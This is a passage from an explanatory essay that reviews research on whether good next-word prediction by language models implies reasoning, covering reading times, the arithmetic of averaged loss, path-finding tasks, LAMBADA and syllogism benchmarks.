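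The new results conflict with the older belief mainly because that belief rested on almost no measurements. Details of method affect the size of the machines' lead, and may determine whether a model as weak as GPT-2 predicts better than people. But they don't seem able to explain a gap as large as the one between 29 and 56 per cent.

### What reading times show

Psychologists can also study people's predictions without asking them to guess. Readers spend less time on words they expect, so reading times indirectly show what they expected. To compare a language model with readers, researchers first predict the time spent on each word from features such as its length and how common it is. Then they add the model's log loss on the word, which psychologists call surprisal, and measure how much the reading-time predictions improve. The bigger the improvement, the better the model fits human reading.

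For years, language models that predicted text better also fitted people's reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) recounts that this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onwards, which used larger models and far more training text. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 small fitted reading times better than both simple word-counting models and GPT-3. The newer models predict text too well to match readers, because they assign high probability to words that slow readers down.

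Oh and Linzen think that memory explains this in two ways. One is memory of the training text. Many people never learned, or have forgotten, that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" should end with "Tupelo", but the fact probably appears many times in a large model's training text. A typical English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Models also forget much less of their training text than people forget of what they read, and can sometimes repeat long passages word for word. This helps them predict idioms and famous documents as well as facts. Few people, for example, could recite the Declaration of Independence.

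The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that models underestimate how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, and that larger models underestimate it more. Oh and Linzen also describe a study in which some extra training on biology and physics textbooks helped a model fit readers who knew those subjects, but too much made the fit worse.

The other kind is memory of the current text. Nearly all mainstream language models use a design called the transformer, which can look back at every earlier word in its window without any of them fading. A reader halfway through a long novel may have forgotten how the characters are related, but the model still has every name available. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People guess them less accurately, and on a second reading they don't speed up as much as they would if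 they remembered the passage word for word.

Oh and Linzen suggest that this memory also helps models with garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong structure. In "The old man the boat", most people read "man" as a noun and get stuck, but it is a verb meaning "crew", and its subject is "the old". Models' measured surprise at such sentences is only mild, possibly because they can track several possible structures at once. Several studies support the general idea, finding that models matched readers more closely when researchers weakened the models' access to earlier words.

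In the 2025 preprint of the same article, Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation observational and preliminary. Most of it comes from people reading news and stories, where nobody controlled what the readers knew or had to remember. They propose testing knowledge directly, for instance by asking readers whether they knew where Elvis was born.

### Is memory the right explanation?

The garden-path example now looks weaker. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (2026), Timkey, Huang and colleagues, including Oh and Linzen, tracked the eyes of 368 people reading sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion" and compared the results with 409 sets of predictions from language models. The models predicted the delay fairly well when readers carried straight on past the surprising word, but failed when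 readers went back. People spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading, while the largest increase any model predicted was 29 milliseconds, according to the US National Science Foundation's summary, *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that the rereading comes from detecting and repairing a mistake, which is a different process from predicting the next word. If so, the models' mild surprise needn't mean that they remember more than people do. The models may predict words much as readers do, but readers then have the extra work of detecting and repairing the mistake.

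Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a rival explanation for the whole decline. They think reading times mainly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous word. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need some of that time to plan their next movement, so they often move on before the brain has fully understood the sentence so far. Language models learn these simple statistics early in training and later move away from them. The models Michaelov and Levy tested generally fit reading times best when their predictions were closest to those statistics.

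If Michaelov and Levy are right, reading times reflect a quick and shallow kind of expectation, so a model could fit them badly and still match what people would predict if they stopped to think.

There is some evidence that larger models agree better with people's considered guesses. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared models with people on about 3,000 unfinished sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. Within a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the larger ones generally matched the human answers better. But even the best model gave a probability of only about 1/4 to words that three in four people had chosen. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often answered "hive", while the model's top answer was "swarm".

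Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, tested small models on the same sentences. One model's probabilities had a correlation of about 0.43 with people's answers and 0.92 with GPT-2. Agreement with people was lowest on the less popular answers, perhaps partly because few people gave them.

### Human-like predictions inside larger models

A language model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and most reading studies use only the output of the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also took predictions from the earlier layers of 21 models, with up to 66 billion parameters, by applying each model's final output step to those layers. When they used each model's best layer, the larger models usually fitted human data at least as well as the smaller ones. Small models still fitted better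 on one dataset, from a task in which readers choose between two possible next words.

Picking the best layer gives larger models an advantage, since they have more layers to pick from. But Kuribayashi and colleagues found that typically around 80 per cent of a large model's inner layers beat the best result from any last layer in its family, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear what the inner layers share with people. The early ones make little use of context, and their predictions resemble those of a model that uses only one preceding word. They fit eye movements best, as Michaelov and Levy would expect. Later layers fit slower measures better, including a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

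Other brain data point the opposite way. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, compared the final predictions of 17 models with two sets of brain scans and found that larger models fitted both sets worse. When they averaged the scans across people, the trend was no longer statistically significant in one of the sets.

The decline doesn't appear in every language or text either. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes from scratch on Chinese text and compared them with three collections of eye-tracking data. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, gave the best fit for readers of a translated detective novel but the worst for encyclopedia-style passages. For news reports, the larger models also fitted early eye movements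 worse. The models drifted away from simple word statistics in all three cases, so that drift can't fully explain the decline. The novel was the only story, but it differed from the other texts in too many other ways to show that being a story made the difference. Kuribayashi and colleagues also found mixed results across 13 languages.

So we can't say that better predictors always become less like human readers. The studies differ on how closely models resemble people, but none suggests that people now predict the actual next word as well as models do.

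Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people still wrote more coherently than GPT-2, even though it could already predict text better than they could. Models of that size reasoned poorly. They did better than people on average partly because they had learned more names, facts and phrases, and could look back at earlier words that people had to remember. Matching an average person's prediction score therefore can't require human reasoning. Knowledge is more likely to be required, since a predictor that has never learned where Elvis was born has little basis for favouring Tupelo over Memphis.

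## Can a good average score hide missing reasoning?

The arithmetic of averages explains how a model can predict text better than people do and still reason poorly. Suppose that 2 per cent of the tokens in some body of text depend on an inference, like the "mortal" that completes the argument about Socrates, while the rest depend on spelling, grammar, common phrases and so on. A person and a machine predict all of it, with these average losses:

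| | Ordinary tokens (98%) | Tokens that need inference (2%) | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.6 bits | 0.5 bits | 3.538 bits |
| Machine | 3.5 bits | 5 bits | 3.530 bits |

The person's average loss is 0.98 × 3.6 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 3.538 bits, and the machine's is 0.98 × 3.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 3.530 bits, which is lower by 0.008. But on the words that require inference, the person's loss of 0.5 bits means giving the right word a probability of about 71 per cent, while the machine's loss of 5 bits means giving it 1 chance in 32. So the machine has the better average even though it mostly can't make the inferences.

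In general, let f be the fraction of tokens that need inference, a the machine's advantage in bits on the other tokens, and d its deficit on the ones that need inference. The machine gains (1 − f)a on average and loses fd, so it does at least as well as the person when

(1 − f)a ≥ fd

In the example, the gain is 0.098 bits and the loss is 0.090. With the same a and d, the machine would stay ahead until f reached a/(a + d), about 2.2 per cent.

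If inference matters less often, the machine can do far worse at it. A machine that treated all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely would lose 15.6 bits each time. It could do this at about one token in 150 and still tie with the person if it did just a tenth of a bit better on every other token.

The real advantage is probably much bigger than that, since GPT-3's best guess at the next token was right 56 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for people. A machine that got every inference in the example wrong would lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy.

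It's unclear how anyone would measure f for ordinary text, partly because inference often narrows the choice without settling it. *BOW* gives the example of a woman called Mary who works in a hospital and deals with patients and other medical staff. The next words are "Mary is a". A good reasoner might give "nurse" and "doctor" a probability of 1/2 each and lose 1 bit whichever comes next. A machine that gave each of them 1/8 would lose 3 bits, only 2 more than the reasoner. If it averaged 0.1 bits better than the reasoner on all other tokens, it could fail like this on nearly 5 per cent of tokens without scoring worse overall.

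### How small the missing part can be

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that can't connect names with pronouns might give "he" and "she" equal probabilities, which adds 1 bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, so Gwern's figure of under 0.02 is correct.

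The effect is even smaller in real text, because few sentences contain such a choice. If one comes up every 2,000 characters, or roughly once a page, guessing adds 0.0005 bits per character to the average. The best and worst of Cover and King's bettors differed by 0.61 bits per character, more than a thousand times as much.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, takes this worry much further. The post argues that most of the abilities we care about might lie in "the very last tiny sliver of loss", where the differences are too small for ordinary test sets to distinguish from noise. It accepts that more data and computing power will keep lowering the loss, perhaps all the way to the entropy of text, and that a model which had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of human abilities. But the reductions in loss achievable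 in practice may not bring much of that ability.

nostalgebraist presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence for it. The post is an unfinished draft that nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed when it was published, and its forecast that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way GPT-3 wasn't has turned out wrong. Still, the point about noise is sound, and we can roughly quantify it.

The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. Suppose the difference between two predictors' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 bits. By the usual rule of two standard errors, a researcher needs (2 × 2 / 0.001)² tokens, or 16 million, to tell an average difference of 0.001 bits from chance. Detecting a difference a hundred times smaller takes 160 billion tokens.

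Unlike a program, people can't score millions of tokens. The players in Shlegeris and colleagues' guessing game made 18,530 guesses in total. With that many guesses, the smallest difference a researcher could detect would be about 0.03 bits, nearly four times the machine's winning margin in the example above. So comparing people's and machines' averages can't reveal small differences, let alone which tokens they come from.

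### A choice surrounded by easy tokens

Researchers have built artificial tasks in which they know exactly which token needs thought. The best known comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Imagine a star-shaped map, where several paths lead away from a central point and never meet again. Each point has a random number. The model sees the connections in shuffled order, then the start and the goal, and has to write out the route:

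- Connections: 8→22, 5→12, 31→8, 40→17, 5→31, 12→40
- Start and goal: 5, 17
- Answer: 5, 12, 40, 17

The easy way to solve this is to work backwards. The only connection to 17 comes from 40, and the only connection to 40 comes from 12, which connects directly to the start.

In training, though, a language model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it. Given "5, 12", it can find 40 from the connection that begins with 12, and then find 17 in the same way, without using the goal. This trick fails only at the first step, where two connections begin with 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues.

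A model that relies on this trick can get a very good score. If there are five paths and the answer is 20 numbers long, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest gets 96 per cent of the tokens right, as long as it sees the correct earlier ones. Its average loss is only about 0.12 bits per token. But when it has to write the whole route itself, it reaches the goal one time in five, no better than picking a path at random.

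Real models behaved roughly this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including GPT-2 and Mamba (which isn't a transformer), on 200,000 of these maps. The models fit the training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they chose the right path about as often as chance. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not the goal was there. Yet even models trained from scratch could learn the task when the researchers reversed the answers so that each began at the goal.

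The trick also makes the first step harder to learn. Once the model can look up every other token, it can learn to plan only from the first step, and predicting that step correctly requires working back through the whole path without a mistake. A method that gets most of the way back is usually no better than a guess, so the model can't learn the full solution gradually. Arvid Frydenlund's follow-up paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), shows this happening during training. The model learned the start first, then the goal, then the points in between, while its accuracy on the first step of new maps stayed at chance.

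Bachmann and Nagarajan separate this problem from a more familiar criticism of language models, that small errors add up. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each token has about an 87 per cent chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, so an average accuracy of 99 per cent can be misleading in this way too. But a model that usually predicts the right next step might recover by checking its work and going back. Going back doesn't help a model that never learned to choose the first step, because it has no better choice to make.

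They suspect that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist who opens with a conflict may already have in mind the backstory that will later resolve it. A model could learn to write a resolution that fits the conflict and backstory already on the page without learning to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. This is a plausible guess about ordinary text, but they didn't test it.

### Can models learn to find the path?

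Later work has weakened the claim that next-token prediction can't teach this task. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) describes several small changes that let a model learn it with otherwise standard training. One is to hide some of the earlier tokens in the answer so the model can't always look up the next one. Frydenlund concludes that the original claim is unfounded or at least extremely limited. However, his models still failed the unmodified task, even on maps with only nine points, and most of his fixes worked less well as the maps grew.

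In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) got ordinary left-to-right transformers to solve the task almost perfectly in most of their settings. They trained the models to predict the text of the map as well as the answer, and they used up to 50 million examples instead of 200,000. The first change makes the experiment more realistic, because language models normally train on whole texts. But 50 million examples is a huge number for a puzzle that a person could learn from one or two, and the models needed even more for some of the larger maps.

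Other kinds of training work better. Diffusion models can fill in the tokens of a text in any order. In Trainin and colleagues' experiments, they needed far fewer examples because they wrote the route backwards from the goal. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports near-perfect accuracy for most of its diffusion models on maps with five paths, compared with about 20 per cent for left-to-right models. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a transformer solved maps of this size once it also learned to predict the order of later tokens.

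Size alone has helped less than one might expect. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models to give only the first step of the route, without writing out any reasoning, and counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than chance. A tiny transformer trained from scratch succeeded on paths of up to three steps. GPT-4o reached five steps after extra training on the task, and the much newer GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in its prompt.

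Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward steps before answering, and the models solved 20-step paths after only 20 rounds of adjustment. The task is therefore easy for language models that have learned to work through it in writing. It is still hard for them to discover the method from correct answers alone and carry it out without writing out the steps. More training might eventually fix this, but a model can have an excellent average score before it has learned to plan.

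### Tests made of difficult words

One way to avoid this problem is to choose test texts in which f is large. If half of the tokens in the opening example depended on inference, the person would average 2.05 bits and the machine 4.25, so the person would clearly score better.

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) made an early test of this kind in *The LAMBADA dataset*. They took short passages from unpublished novels and asked readers to guess the last word. In one, the narrator sits under a tree with a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water, and the passage ends "It almost made up for the lack of". Most of us would say "coffee", but hardly anyone could guess it from the last sentence alone.

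To find such passages, the researchers first discarded any in which at least one of four simple language models gave the last word a probability of 0.00175 or more. Next, one person read the whole passage and guessed the word. If they were right, a second person tried. If both succeeded, up to ten others saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. The passage went into the test only if none of this last group guessed the word. About one candidate in 25 was kept, which left 10,022 passages averaging about 75 tokens.

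No language model that Paperno and colleagues tested got more than 1 per cent of the words right. On unfiltered passages from the same novels, the best model got 21.9 per cent, so an average over ordinary passages hid the models' almost total failure on the filtered ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers had removed words that similar models could predict, but people had guessed the words that remained.

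LAMBADA also has a shortcut, which is to pick a word from the passage. More than 80 per cent of the missing words appear earlier in the passage, and 48 per cent are names. Choosing a random capitalised word from the passage is right 7.3 per cent of the time, which beat all the language models. *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, by Chu, Wang and colleagues, raised the best score to 49 per cent in 2017. Its models could only choose a word from the passage, so they could never have answered "coffee".

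*Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) gives a score of 63.2 per cent for the largest version of GPT-2 and cites Chu and colleagues' estimate of 86 per cent for people. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent, or 86.4 per cent with a few solved examples in its prompt. So a model had reached the human estimate within four years.

Researchers still use the test to compare small models. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), models trained on about 100 billion tokens, a small number by current standards, scored between 42 and 48 per cent.

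The jump from 76.2 to 86.4 per cent illustrates another of nostalgebraist's points, that a model can have an ability without showing it. Without solved examples, for instance, the prompt may not make clear that the answer should be a single word that ends the sentence. Nostalgebraist argues that the fairest test is to train a model briefly on the task, much as an experimenter puts food at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can learn the way. Otherwise, a special test can make reasoning seem absent when the model has only misinterpreted the task.

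A high score on LAMBADA is better evidence of reasoning than a low average loss on web pages, but it is still an average. A model that got all the names right and half of the other words would score 74 per cent, and the words it missed might be the ones that the reader has to infer from the scene, like "coffee". To see whether they are, researchers have to break down the results by type of word, and then perhaps by type of inference.

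### From the average to every text

A model can match people's average score at predicting text and still fail wherever the next word depends on reasoning, so matching that average does not support the argument that good predictors must reason.

Requiring a machine to match people on every text avoids this objection, because a good prediction about Elvis Presley then can't make up for a bad one about Socrates. Gwern's essay uses this stricter standard in describing a model that predicts the next character as well as a person "for every string". The standard has to apply to each prediction within a text, because an average over one book can hide a failure just as an average over many books can. The murderer's name may be one word in a novel of 80,000, so a machine could predict the novel as a whole better than a reader does without being able to identify the murderer.

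A nearly perfect average score would also limit how much reasoning could be missing. No predictor can beat the true probabilities on average in any context, so if a machine's average loss is within ε bits of the entropy, its average shortfall on a fraction f of the tokens can't be more than ε/f bits. If ε is 0.01 bits and f is 2 per cent, the limit is half a bit. This limit doesn't hold when we compare the machine with people, because their average loss is far enough above the entropy that a machine could match it by beating them on ordinary words and failing on the rest. We also can't apply the limit to real text yet, because estimates of the entropy of web text differ by about 0.1 bits per character, or several tenths of a bit per token.

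So researchers have to test for parity on every text by sampling. If a machine passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from one kind of text, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 1,000 texts of that kind, but they learn nothing about other kinds. They also need reliable human answers for each text they sample, which are expensive. To make LAMBADA, which tests only the last words of passages from novels, Paperno and colleagues showed people more than 200,000 passages and paid an average of $1.24 for each one they kept.

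## What does completing a syllogism correctly show?

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about how three classes or things are related. Syllogisms are a good test of reasoning because logic determines which conclusions follow. Psychologists have also recorded people's answers for decades, so researchers can compare a language model's answers both with the correct ones and with those of people, whose writing the model learned from.

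### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A conclusion is believable if it fits what people know about the world. Validity and believability are independent, and Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

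| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk |
| Invalid | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects |

The argument about whales is valid despite its false first premise, because whales would have to walk if all mammals did. The arguments about roses and mice have the same form as each other. Most readers see immediately that the one about mice is bad, and the one about roses looks better only because roses are flowers.

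Traditional syllogisms use four kinds of statement: "all A are B", "no A are B", "some A are B" and "some A are not B". Each premise can be any of these, with its two terms in either order, which makes 64 possible pairs of premises. If every class has at least one member, 27 pairs imply a conclusion and the other 37 do not. The term that appears in both premises, called the middle term, never appears in the conclusion. In the argument about Socrates, the middle term is "man".

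### Four routes to "mortal"

A model could complete "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is" with "mortal" in at least four ways. It could recall the sentence from its training text. It could repeat a prominent word from the premises. It could choose a word that is true of Socrates regardless of the premises. Or it could apply the form of the argument, by which anything true of all men is true of each man. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the argument.

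| Change | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | All blargs are zimons; Dax is a blarg; so Dax is a zimon | Recalling the sentence, or choosing what is true anyway |
| Reordered premises | Socrates is a man; all men are mortal; so Socrates is mortal | Repeating whichever term comes in a certain place |
| A conclusion that conflicts with belief | All men are immortal; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is immortal | Choosing what is true anyway |
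| Invalid premises | All men are mortal; Fido is mortal; so Fido is a man | Accepting any conclusion built from the right words |

No single change to the syllogism is enough to rule out shortcuts. Even with invented words like "blargs," a model might copy "zimon" because of its position. A model that always copied the last property mentioned would pass on the reordered version, even though it would fail on the usual one about Socrates.

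Tests also need invalid arguments because a model that accepts every argument gets all the valid ones right. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that most of the 29 models tested tended to give the same answer, "yes" or "no", regardless of the question, and only 9 cleared a minimum standard based on random guessing. Writing a negation with a prefix instead of the word "not" changed the results by up to 64 points.

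### People make mistakes too

People don't reliably apply the form either. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90 per cent of the time if the conclusions were believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.

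For example, suppose that all students read and some people who read write essays. Many people will agree that some students must write essays. If the second premise is instead that some people who read are professors, far fewer will agree that some students must be professors. Neither conclusion follows, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students.

People also make mistakes when they have no beliefs about the conclusion. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) used data from 139 people who answered questions about all 64 pairs of premises. On the 27 pairs that have a valid conclusion, people were right only about half the time. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people concluded that no artists are chemists. But an artist could be a chemist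 without being a baker. The premises do imply that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists, but people gave that answer only 3 per cent of the time.

This complicates the argument that good prediction requires good reasoning. Suppose that 80 people in 100 write the popular wrong conclusion, 3 write the valid one, and 17 write that nothing follows. A predictor that matched these frequencies would give the valid conclusion a probability of 3 per cent, and its average loss would be about 0.84 bits per answer. A logician who gave the valid conclusion a probability of 90 per cent and the other two answers 5 per cent each would predict these people much worse, with an average loss of about 4.2 bits, despite reasoning better.

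Most text doesn't come from psychology experiments, though. A logic textbook would normally print the valid conclusion, and the sentence about Socrates nearly always ends with "mortal". To predict both textbooks and experiments well, a predictor would have to work out who was writing, then produce the valid conclusion for the textbook and the popular mistake for the experiment. It would still need valid inference, and would also have to learn the errors people make. As Yudkowsky argued, predicting an error is different from being prone to it.

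They also make a model's wrong answers hard to interpret. A model that accepts the argument about roses may be unable to detect that the argument is invalid, or it may be continuing the text as most people would.

### Early comparisons with people

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether language models share people's belief bias. They wrote new syllogisms so that the models couldn't have memorised them, and gave them believable, unbelievable or meaningless conclusions. They tested five models on these, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and in 2023 they tested several hundred people in the UK.

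People and models were both only moderately accurate, and both did better when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. The main weakness of both was a tendency to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Even within one type of problem, those that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. The models were less confident on problems that took people longer.

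The models differed more when the syllogisms used invented words. Google's PaLM 2 models still responded to whether the argument was valid, but GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to accept these arguments whether or not they were valid. This suggests that some models depended heavily on familiar content, even though their scores on ordinary syllogisms looked similar to people's.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared bias. Models may copy it from people's faulty arguments, or models and people may acquire it separately because it is useful. Most of what people write about everyday things is true, so a predictor that favours true statements will usually do well. The second explanation implies that a model could become biased even if its training text contained no faulty arguments. The experiments couldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody controlled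 what text the models were trained on.

Eisape and colleagues compared people with four sizes of PaLM 2 on syllogisms, using unrelated terms such as "hunters", "analysts" and "swimmers" to keep beliefs from affecting the answers. The models had no post-training, so the results reflect what they learned from predicting text, although the prompt told them to think step by step.

On the 27 pairs of premises that imply a conclusion, the best model got about 75 per cent right, compared with about 50 per cent for people. But the models almost never answered "nothing follows", which is the right answer for the other 37 pairs. People avoid this answer too, but much less. A model that got 75 per cent of the first group right and none of the second would score only 32 per cent overall. So the study's conclusion that larger models were more logical than people holds only for the first group. The prompt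 may be partly responsible, because Eisape and colleagues found another way of asking that could get the models to answer "nothing follows".

Larger models did better on some problems that people find hard, but worse on others. Given "some bakers are artists" and "no bakers are chemists", people barely did better than chance, while two of the larger models did much better. But on another problem, where people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists, every model had very low accuracy, and larger models tended to do worse. Larger models' confident wrong conclusions were also more like people's.

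Meta's Llama 2 models had about the same average accuracy as people on the solvable problems. But they did poorly on "some A are B; all B are C", which people find easy.

### Nearly perfect scores

Accuracy has since risen sharply. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each, one with invented words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6 per cent right, and five other models scored above 95 per cent. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, got 51.9 per cent.

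Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism 99 per cent of the time. This consistency, together with its accuracy, makes it very unlikely that the model relied on remembered sentences or the order of the premises. Consistency alone proves little, because a model can achieve it by rejecting almost every syllogism. That is mainly why Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answer to ordinary and meaningless versions 92 per cent of the time.

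Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias by taking each model's accuracy when logic and belief agreed and subtracting its accuracy when they conflicted. Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap over all 14 was 10.8 points. The gap was under 2 points for the four most accurate models but 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The biggest gaps are misleading because the researchers counted meaningless conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in which logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 in which they "conflicted". A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 per cent of valid arguments, and this tendency to reject arguments would by itself produce a gap of about 43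 points. The same tendency in Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking would explain all of its 28-point gap.

The small gaps are more trustworthy, since a model that gets nearly everything right has little room for bias. The best models' answers matched believability only about 52 per cent of the time, which shows that they did what they were asked to do, judge whether the conclusion followed. A flawless logician's answers would match believability 51 per cent of the time on these 160 arguments. The result therefore doesn't support Poddar and colleagues' further conclusion that the best models are poor at judging whether a statement is plausible.

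SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, set a more balanced test in 2026. Its main dataset had 960 English syllogisms, split almost equally among the four combinations of validity and believability. Other parts of the competition used several languages or added irrelevant premises. The organisers ranked entries by a score that rose with accuracy and fell with belief bias.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, describe an entry that got 95.3 per cent of the main test right but came 19th of 35. They also found that the penalty for bias was unreliable because the test had only 191 syllogisms. An unbiased system with 98 per cent accuracy would appear biased by about 2.3 points on average, because of where its few mistakes happened to fall. Only four entries showed more bias than chance could easily explain.

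Some of these scores don't measure a language model's own reasoning. Kartáč and colleagues had a small model translate each statement into logical notation, then used a theorem-proving program to check whether the conclusion followed. On 500 practice problems, this system was 95.8 per cent accurate, while the same model judging the arguments directly was 84.2 per cent accurate and showed much more belief bias. When the model had to check the translated arguments itself, its accuracy was only 79.2 per cent. It could translate the premises correctly but often made mistakes in working out what they implied.

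Larger models needed less help. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had three models, given different prompts, cast five votes in total on each argument. The majority was right 93.4 per cent of the time. It did worst, at 90.2 per cent, on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which people also get wrong most often. Using a logic program to settle 3–2 votes raised overall accuracy to 94.3 per cent. The logic program did badly when it decided every case, because a language model had to translate the arguments for it and sometimes misread phrases such as "there are no humans that are not made of glass".

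Another entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reduced belief bias by converting each argument to an abstract structure before judging it. This fits the idea that the content of an argument interfered with logic the systems could otherwise handle.

At this level of accuracy, mistakes in the test matter too. Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 errors on the practice problems and found that 10 came from wrong labels and only two were clearly the system's fault. One mislabeled argument stated that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and concluded that no birds can fly. The dataset marked it as invalid, though the conclusion follows from the premises.

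### Following the answer through the model

Correct answers leave open how a model reached them. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium, a 345-million-parameter model, that complete arguments such as:

All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The right completion is C, and the most likely mistake is B, because the first premise already contains "all A are B". The model counted as correct if it gave C a higher probability than B, which it did 67 per cent of the time.

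The researchers found a rough sequence of steps inside the model. Early layers favour B, in effect repeating the first premise. The other steps use attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and one head then suppresses B. Later heads copy C to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

To find the heads that connect the premises, Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with a new letter, so that the premises no longer shared a term. The prediction moved towards B. They then reran the altered argument, each time replacing one head's activity with its activity from the original argument. Restoring the head that suppresses B moved the prediction back towards C. This is good evidence that the head responds to the link between the premises, since only the link had changed.

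The researchers then tested the whole set of heads by replacing their activity with its average, which made the model perform worse. Doing the same to all the other heads left its performance intact. The same heads also worked when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "each A is B" instead of "all A are B". The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of familiar sentences.

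The result changed when the arguments used ordinary words instead of letters. The heads were still necessary, but they were enough only when the premises were true, as in an argument that all men are mortal. When a premise was false, as in "all people are blond", other heads must have contributed. Kim and colleagues then changed the subject of the argument, which shouldn't affect whether C is a better answer than B. The average change in the model's preference for the right answer was almost zero with letters, but the preference fell sharply with words. The model's knowledge about the words was interfering with the part that handled the argument's form.

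Suppressing the repeated term is a sensible method, because the middle term never belongs in the conclusion. But it is narrower than understanding validity. The study tested only valid forms, and a system that simply dropped the repeated term could also draw a conclusion from premises that imply nothing. GPT-2 Medium also wasn't good at most of the valid forms. For example, given "no A are B" and "all C are B", it should complete "therefore, no A are" with C, but it did so only 4 per cent of the time, presumably because answering B let it repeat the first premise.

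Similar patterns appeared in several other models, including Llama 3.2 1B, but the small Qwen models suppressed the middle term at a different point in the text. Extra training on critical-thinking texts barely changed the pattern in GPT-2 Medium. Ordinary text prediction was therefore enough to produce a limited method of inference, though Kim and colleagues think this method differs from how human experts apply logical rules.

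### Why belief gets mixed up with logic

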